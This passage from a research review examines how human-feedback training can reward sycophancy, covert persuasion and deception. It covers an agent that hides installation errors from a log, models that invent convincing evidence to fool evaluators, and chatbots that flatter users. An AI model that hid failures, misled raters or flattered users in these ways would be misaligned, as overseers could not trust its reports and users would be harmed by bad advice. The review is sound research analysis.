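The results for medical questions are less clear. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. In single-turn trials, the user included a false claim in the original question, while in multi-turn trials, the user raised the same claim as an objection after the model had answered. Models gave in 2.53% of the time in single-turn trials and 6.99% in multi-turn trials. Four of the five models followed this pattern, while GPT-OSS-120B gave in slightly more often in single-turn trials, though less than 1% of the time in both.

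The two rates measure different events. The multi-turn trials counted only cases in which the model's first answer was correct, so giving in meant abandoning a correct answer. In single-turn trials, it meant accepting a false claim in the original question. SycEval, an earlier study that used the same collection of medical questions, found more sycophancy when the claim came before the model's answer. In the newer study, citing invented sources made models more likely to accept a claim in the original question, but less likely to accept one raised as an objection to their answer. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model examines the sources more closely when it has already answered the question, and its written reasoning is consistent with that.

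Tests of a single reply clearly miss a lot of sycophancy, but the three studies don't show that training on single replies caused it. They compared finished models and didn't vary the slice that raters saw in training. A chatbot trained on ratings of whole conversations might also give in on the twelfth turn, especially if its raters liked conversations that ended in agreement.

Discouraging agreement can create another problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to prioritize accuracy, sycophancy fell in all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate dropped from 64% to 7%. But in the scenarios that tested emotional support, the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 42%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem in the four models tested, although they reduced sycophancy less.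 The study instructed models that were already trained, but a reward that penalized every sign of agreement could plausibly teach the same coldness.

### Would better-informed raters still prefer agreement?

The mechanism so far depends on raters lacking information. A rival explanation is that people enjoy agreement and would reward it whatever they knew. If so, showing raters more would do little to reduce sycophancy.

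*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. These raters had lived through the conflict and taken part in the whole conversation, so they knew far more than a contractor reading one reply.

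Participants still preferred the chatbot that endorsed them, so seeing the whole conversation evidently isn't enough to remove the preference for agreement. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 people in total, participants rated affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. After the live conversations, people who had talked with the affirming chatbot were also 13% more inclined to use it again, about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

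The participants still lacked information that might have changed their minds. In the two related experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes from an online forum, but Cheng and colleagues didn't tell them that the forum's members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may have narrowed what people considered when rating the replies. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which suggests many took the replies for sound judgment and weren't knowingly choosing flattery.

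Other evidence suggests that raters don't have a fixed preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred a correction when it came with an explanation, and the raters in Community Alignment slightly favored less agreeable replies to users who were wrong about moral questions. But those raters were mostly judging other people's beliefs, and people may find it harder to welcome criticism of their own behavior.

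Both explanations are probably partly true, and they call for different remedies. More information can help a rater who mistakes flattery for good advice, but not one who recognizes the flattery and wants it anyway. Researchers would have to ask people to rate the advice again once its consequences are known to tell the two apart. Someone who lost a friend after being told they had done nothing wrong might no longer give that advice the higher score. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make amends immediately after the conversation and didn't follow the conflicts further.

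## Can a rating given at the end of a conversation capture what happens to the user later?

A rater who reads a whole conversation sees every message, but the transcript ends before the user acts on the advice. In the example about quitting a job, the resignation and the unpaid rent come after the last message, so a rater judging the advice has to predict them.

Much of that forecast depends on what the chatbot wrote. If it described a strong job market and a user with excellent prospects, resigning will look like a good plan whether or not the description was true. A chatbot trained on such ratings can earn more reward either by giving better advice or by making the future sound better than it will be.

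### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy, which is to show raters what happened next, or a simulation of it, before they give a rating. The initials stand for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The method starts from the user's utility, meaning the total benefit the user gets in the period after the conversation:

U = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^N r_N

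Here r_t is the benefit at step t, N is the number of steps considered, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor per step. The utility can be estimated from two points of view:

- Foresight value is the average of U over the futures that a person expects after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the average of U over the futures that a simulator produces.

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on foresight value, meaning how well the user expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can inflate it by raising those expectations. A developer who simulates what happens to the user later can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, so that the chatbot's words affect the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do.

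Hindsight must also reach far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who sees enough of the consequences makes almost the same comparisons as one who sees all of them. The consequences beyond step N can change the difference in utility between two conversations by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a day and the daily benefit ranges from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, 50 days of hindsight bring this limit below 0.05, but 756 days are needed if γ is 0.99, where events several months away still matter. The proof concerns how much of the future a rater sees and doesn't cover mistakes in a simulation.

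### A shop assistant that knows the products

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features. The customer couldn't see the features and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer bought one of the products or nothing, and the researchers scored the result:

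- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and acted as the rater. It compared the service at two stores, either right after the conversations or after also learning something about how the purchases turned out. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons of each kind and trained small chatbots on them. The two kinds differed mainly in whether the rater saw an outcome, so the experiment is a more direct test than most of how the behavior shown to a rater affects a trained model.

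Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that satisfied customers but often led them to buy unsuitable products. In one version of the experiment, which used the model Llama 2 7B, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers had bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot trained with hindsight reached an average utility of 0.18. When a customer wanted 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it, the first chatbot said that two did, while the second said that none did.

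### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

Suppose the chatbot can either lie about a television or admit that none of the three is suitable. If it lies, the customer is 95% sure of getting the cheapest suitable set. The expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.9. If it tells the truth, the customer buys nothing.

| Chatbot's reply | Utility the customer expects | Utility with an accurate simulator | Average utility with a simulator that is wrong 20% of the time |
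|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, customer buys | 0.9 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Truth, customer buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are invented. Random mistakes by the simulator make the lie look less harmful than it is, but honesty still scores higher unless the simulator is wrong more than half the time. A more emphatic lie could raise the customer's expectation from 0.9 to nearly 1 but would leave the −0.6 unchanged, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating to a customer who would have bought the television anyway.

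Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large simulator with the small model they were training. The small model predicted outcomes less accurately, but the resulting chatbot still reached a utility of 0.12, close to the 0.18 with the large simulator and far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

Some incentives to mislead could remain. If a simulator consistently overrates one brand, a chatbot can earn reward by steering customers toward that brand, even though its descriptions don't influence the simulator. The rater also reads the conversation, so charm can still affect the score.

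### Rating the same advice twice

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and the other with hindsight (RLHS). Participants asked about the products, received prepared replies from the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

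| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

Higher immediate ratings went with higher utility for the RLHS chatbot, but there was no significant relationship for the RLHF chatbot. A rating at the end of a conversation can evidently be a useful sign of what happens later, as long as the chatbot describes the options truthfully. Training on those ratings can teach the chatbot to stop describing them truthfully, and the ratings are then no longer a useful sign.

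The study used only ten shopping scenarios and typically took people about five minutes. Participants never had to use a bad television, and they gave the "later" rating moments after the first. People tested the finished chatbots, but both had learned from simulated raters. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority always preferred the same store as the model. But with so few scenarios, a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten in about 6% of such checks.

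### Beyond products with checkable features

Shopping recommendations are easy to judge in hindsight because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, the chatbot can look up the answer, and the customer's requirement stays the same. A developer could catch most of the chatbot's lies by comparing its claims with the product table, without simulating any outcomes. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses, but those tasks also used lists of features and prices.

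Advice about quitting a job would be much harder to simulate. The outcome depends on the job market, the user's savings and how the user copes with uncertainty. Models that simulate users already differ from real people within a single conversation, and their errors could grow when they predict months of someone's life. People also value the same outcome differently. One person may accept six months without work to get out of a job they hated, while another may find it disastrous. Liang and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and the individual user.

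Luck can also distort ratings based on later results. Someone might follow good advice, move to a promising company and lose the new job when the company collapses. A rater who sees only that result may mark the advice down. A simulator can reduce this problem by playing out the same decision many times and averaging the results, whereas a real user can report only what happened once.

Limited evidence suggests that the training carries over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues ran a set of standard tests called TrustLLM on chatbots trained only on shopping. Average accuracy on tests of hallucination, or invented information, rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rose to 0.700 with immediate ratings. Learning not to invent product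 features may make a chatbot more truthful in general, but it seems to do little to reduce sycophancy.

### When users have already acted

Real conversations allow a rough comparison of early and late ratings, because some users return to a chat after acting on its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such cases among users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

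A transcript rarely shows what someone's deeper values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms a user's false belief that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion: the user lets the chatbot decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the chatbot writes a user's messages to a romantic interest, and the user sends them unchanged.

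Severe potential was rare in a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also used a Claude model to classify a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample average.

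The pattern was different when the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, which the researchers call actualized disempowerment. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had adopted judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

Hindsight feedback improves a rating only if seeing what happened also corrects the rater's mistake, and the high ratings for false beliefs show that this doesn't always happen. In the random sample, some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret. They had experienced some of the consequences but still interpreted them according to the beliefs that Claude had helped them form. The shoppers, by contrast, were told plainly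 whether their television had the right resolution.

The low ratings for judgments and actions are weaker evidence than they first appear. The classifier often identified actualized harm from expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are likely to rate it poorly, so part of the drop comes from how the cases were selected. This selection also misses users who regretted the advice but never returned to say so.

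Sharma and colleagues also caution that each thumbs rating applies to an entire conversation, and that they don't know how the same user would have rated different replies. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The researchers found the same pattern across subjects, so the popularity of certain topics doesn't fully explain it. But vulnerable users may rate chatbots more generously for other reasons.

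Users' preference for such conversations doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the best using one of Anthropic's preference models, which had been trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The model had apparently not learned the preference seen in the thumbs data, but it did little to filter out disempowering replies either. The grader that identified disempowering replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

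### Liking a chatbot for a month

Some effects of a chatbot build up so gradually that they can't be seen in any single conversation. Training may therefore favor behavior that scores well now over behavior that serves the user later. To look for this short-termism, researchers have to follow the same people and compare their first impressions with how they feel weeks later.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warmer and others colder by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned participants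 to a version and had them rate it after every conversation.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of this behavior in the long run.

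People still found the warm versions more engaging after a month, so a later rating would have weakened the preference without reversing it. A weaker preference could still make a large difference in training. Suppose a reward model turned each point into 0.02 of reward, and the penalty strength τ was 0.1. By the formula in the first section, the first day's ratings would multiply the odds of a warm reply by e^2.2, or about 9, and the twentieth day's by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

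Attachment changed differently from enjoyment. People felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this happened faster with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

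Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, because people can want more of something without liking it, as in some addictions. This matters to a developer that wants to reward long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI said it would after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. If the developer measured satisfaction by whether people kept coming back, a chatbot could score well by making them attached to it, even as they enjoyed it less.

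The link between heavy use and well-being is harder to establish. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People assigned the engaging voice spent the most time with ChatGPT, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

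With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. These advantages faded among heavier users. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less socially active, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

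But participants chose how long to talk, so something else could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. A breakup, for example, might make someone lonelier and lead them to use the chatbot more. The preregistered research questions, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not time spent. Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the drop may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

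More recent work also suggests that one conversation is a poor guide to continued use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions had personal information about the user, from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personal information did. A first-day comparison of two chatbots would have missed much of what shaped people's opinions by the fifth day.

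Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice made people less satisfied with their interactions with other people. They cite another by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that Luettgau's experiment, like the four-week study of warm and cold chatbots, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. If people follow advice without becoming better off, their willingness to follow it is also a poor measure of the outcome.

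### Slow effects can be small

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small influences add up to a large one when a chatbot repeats them for weeks. They studied 3,160 people who had already used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

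| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a specific proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on support may have been zero, since its margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that it was growing.

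One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the chatbot did reach. People whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to raise the policy had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. Passing remarks, even repeated ones, seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

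The result is a reason not to treat every gradual influence as a hidden danger, but it doesn't rule out the effects seen with warm chatbots. A warm chatbot is friendly in almost every message, whereas the covert arguments came up a few times in two months. The chatbot in the study also argued against what people already believed, while a sycophantic one reinforces it. Velez and colleagues studied one policy and changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have more success. But they chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to change.

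Ratings at the end of the eight weeks showed slight signs of the manipulation. People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other participants trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages.

Ratings of single replies might favor covert persuasion over open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert group's conversations and had a chatbot instructed to persuade openly reply to each. A publicly available reward model, which they used as a stand-in for users' preferences, scored the covert chatbot's replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open chatbot's. They didn't report how it scored replies from an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether training on such scores would encourage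 manipulation or only favor its subtler form.

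## What does an AI learn when part of its work is hidden from the rater?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. Instead, the hand learned to hover in front of the object from the camera's viewpoint, which looked like a grasp on screen. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

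From the camera's position, a real grasp and a fake one looked much the same, so raters rewarded both. Chatbots now have many more opportunities to be rewarded for work that only looks right, because they search the web, run programs and change files out of the rater's view. A ChatGPT user, for example, can give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages behind it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system under these conditions, which they call partial observability. Here the rater has to guess what has already happened. As Liang and colleagues point out, hindsight feedback addresses a different problem, in which the rater has to predict what will happen later.

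### The return that training learns

The theory uses four quantities:

- s is a trajectory, meaning everything that happens in one attempt at a task, including what the rater can't see.
- G(s) is its return, the total reward it deserves by the rater's own standards.
- o is the part of the trajectory that the rater sees.
- B(s | o) is the rater's belief, the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o.

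A rater who sees only o has to consider every trajectory that might have produced it. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater values the attempt at the average of their returns, weighted by B, and chooses between two attempts by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the rewards. But the training algorithm treats the rater as having seen everything, so it learns this return instead of the true one:

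G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is what the rater sees when s happens, and s′ is each trajectory that might have happened instead. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF produces the behavior with the highest average G_obs, which is the behavior that looks best to the rater. DPO has the same problem, because it learns from the same comparisons.

### A hidden error

In one example, an AI agent sets up software on a computer, and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It can also add a few characters to the installation command to discard any error message. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried.

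Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the rater dislikes concealment. Not trying is worth 0. When the log shows no error and no success, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The rater's expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

| What the agent did | True value | Value the rater expects |
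|---|---|---|
| Failed and showed the error | −5 | −5 |
| Failed and hid the error | −6 | −1.2 |
| Didn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Showing the error is better by 1, but training favors hiding it by 3.8 because the rater overestimates the hidden failure by 4.8. This happens even though the rater knows about the trick and disapproves of it.

A sufficiently suspicious rater would reverse the result. If the rater believes with probability q that a silent log hides a failure, the expected value of silence is −6q. When q is above 5/6, or about 83%, that is lower than the −5 for showing the error, so training favors showing it.

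How suspicious a rater should be depends on how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings would be right on average if the rater knew exactly how the agent chose its actions and reasoned perfectly about the rest. But training changes how the agent chooses, so a suspicion of 20% might be accurate at the start and far too low once the agent has learned to hide every failure.

### When suspicion rewards display

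A rater's suspicion can also cause the agent to do unnecessary work. Suppose a CUDA installation has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 10 and failure −5. An open attempt is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5), or −3.5 on average, so the agent shouldn't try. But if the rater is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure, the rater values doing nothing at −5.4 on average. Training then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

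Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly hour with an adviser to summarize last week's work. The student could give the summary in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. The longer summary tells the adviser more about the work but wastes the meeting.

In another example, an agent must install NumPy, a Python library. The normal log reports only errors, so an empty log can be a sign of success. The agent can also produce a long log that confirms success, but the rater dislikes reading it. A success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, and a failure is worth −1. The table assumes that half of all attempts succeed.

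| What the agent does | True average value | Value to a rater who thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Value to a rater who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful rater teaches the agent to produce the long log, and the trusting rater teaches it to do nothing. No level of trust would make the normal installation look best, because doing nothing always produces silence, while the installation is silent only when it succeeds. Lang and colleagues give another example in which RLHF wouldn't lead to the best behavior, no matter how the rater chose between what they see.

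### Why one of the two failures must occur

To state their main result, the researchers separate the rater's errors into two kinds:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy, written π, is a rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average errors when the agent follows that policy, J(π) is its average true return, and J_obs(π) is its average return as it looks to the rater. The two failures compare a policy with a reference policy, π_ref:

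- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more, so J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref) and Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref).
- Overjustification: the policy is worse and the rater underestimates it less, so J(π) < J(π_ref) and Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref).

Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive. It is enough that training favors behavior that gives the rater false beliefs.

The theorem assumes that the rater chooses as described above and that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose a policy π* is truly best but doesn't look best to the rater, and another policy π_obs looks best but isn't. Then, compared with π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

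The proof starts from the fact that the gap between apparent and true return always equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's trajectories, this gives:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Since π_obs looks at least as good as π* but is worse, its gap must be larger. Subtracting one policy's equation from the other's and rearranging gives:

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

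At least one bracket must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, the rater overestimates the trained policy more, which is called deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, the rater underestimates it less, which is called overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the rater overestimates it, relative to the better policy, by at least as much as the true return it loses. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater's suspicion is 20%. Showing errors has an average true return of 2.5, and the rater estimates it at 2.5. Hiding them has an average true return of 2, but the rater estimates it at 4.4. The overestimate of 2.4 exceeds the loss of 0.5, so hiding errors looks better to the rater.

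The theorem is nearly true by definition, since a policy can look better than a superior one only if some error in the ratings favors it. It doesn't show how often RLHF goes wrong or how much is lost when it does. Overestimation alone also doesn't show that training has failed, because Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy looks better than it is.

### What can be recovered if the rater's belief is known

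A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for it. In the NumPy example, the distrustful rater values silence at 0.5 and thinks silence has a 10% chance of meaning success. The developer can learn from comparisons between other, fully visible runs that not trying is worth 0. A silent success must therefore be worth 0.5/0.1, or 5, which is correct.

The correction doesn't always work. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Both kinds of success are worth 10, but the rater's choices depend only on their average. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, those choices would fit just as well with a value of 0 for success without discarding errors and 20 for success with it, and an agent trained on those values would arrange to discard errors.

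Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains all changes to the returns that leave the rater's expected return the same whatever the rater sees. Γ (gamma) turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole trajectories, so im Γ contains only the changes that some set of rewards could produce. If only the zero change is in both sets, perfect data from the rater determine the return up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

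The researchers tested the correction in four small simulations, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about silence | Ordinary RLHF | Training that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that it conceals a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that it conceals a failure | Tries openly | Doesn't try (best) |
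| NumPy | 50% | 90% that it means success | Doesn't try | Uses the normal log (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that it means success | Uses the long log | Uses the normal log (best) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modeling the rater's belief fixed three. Ambiguity explains the remaining failure. The second CUDA case was also ambiguous, and the researchers attribute its good result to luck.

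Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. If the ratings leave no ambiguity about the return, small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small mistakes in the learned return. If ambiguity remains, some returns that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF would.

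Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only the rater's beliefs about features that affect the reward, such as whether the program works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes these beliefs and describes ordinary RLHF as assuming they are correct.

### Language models that became more convincing

A rater can also miss something in plain view because there isn't time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for hurried people to catch. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

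The ratings during this training were automated. For the questions, they came from one of two reward models, either a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena or one trained on people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. Using only a couple of simple tests imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

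People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgments. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer or program that an evaluator accepted. The rates cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

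| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reanalyzes the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. When the models were trained with the specialized reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

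The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were more consistent. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

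The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. Yet the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests, and the original model's failed the first one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem.

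### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found that the training Wen and colleagues had presented as standard RLHF was less standard than it seemed. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story. They could not check whether an argument was true, so they could reward it only for how it sounded.

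The model being trained also had too little information. Its copy of each story stopped after a few hundred tokens, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the missing text contained what it needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of earning more reward through correct answers, but it could still do so by sounding convincing.

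They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the answering model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step but removed the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the answering model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original experiment depended on more than the missing text.

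This correction greatly weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when the rater can't check its claims and the model often can't know the answer. Wen and colleagues hadn't mentioned the restricted information in their paper, but they defended it as a realistic part of the design, arguing that people often lack time to check a long source.

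The corrected experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the slice either, because the reward model and the answering model got the full story at the same time. A cleaner test would give the answering model the full story in every run and vary only what the reward model is shown.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether people would have caught the corrected model's mistakes more easily. They also didn't retrain models with the specialized reward model or on the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The researchers still think the underlying risk is plausible, and they accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products.

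### Models that anticipate the grader

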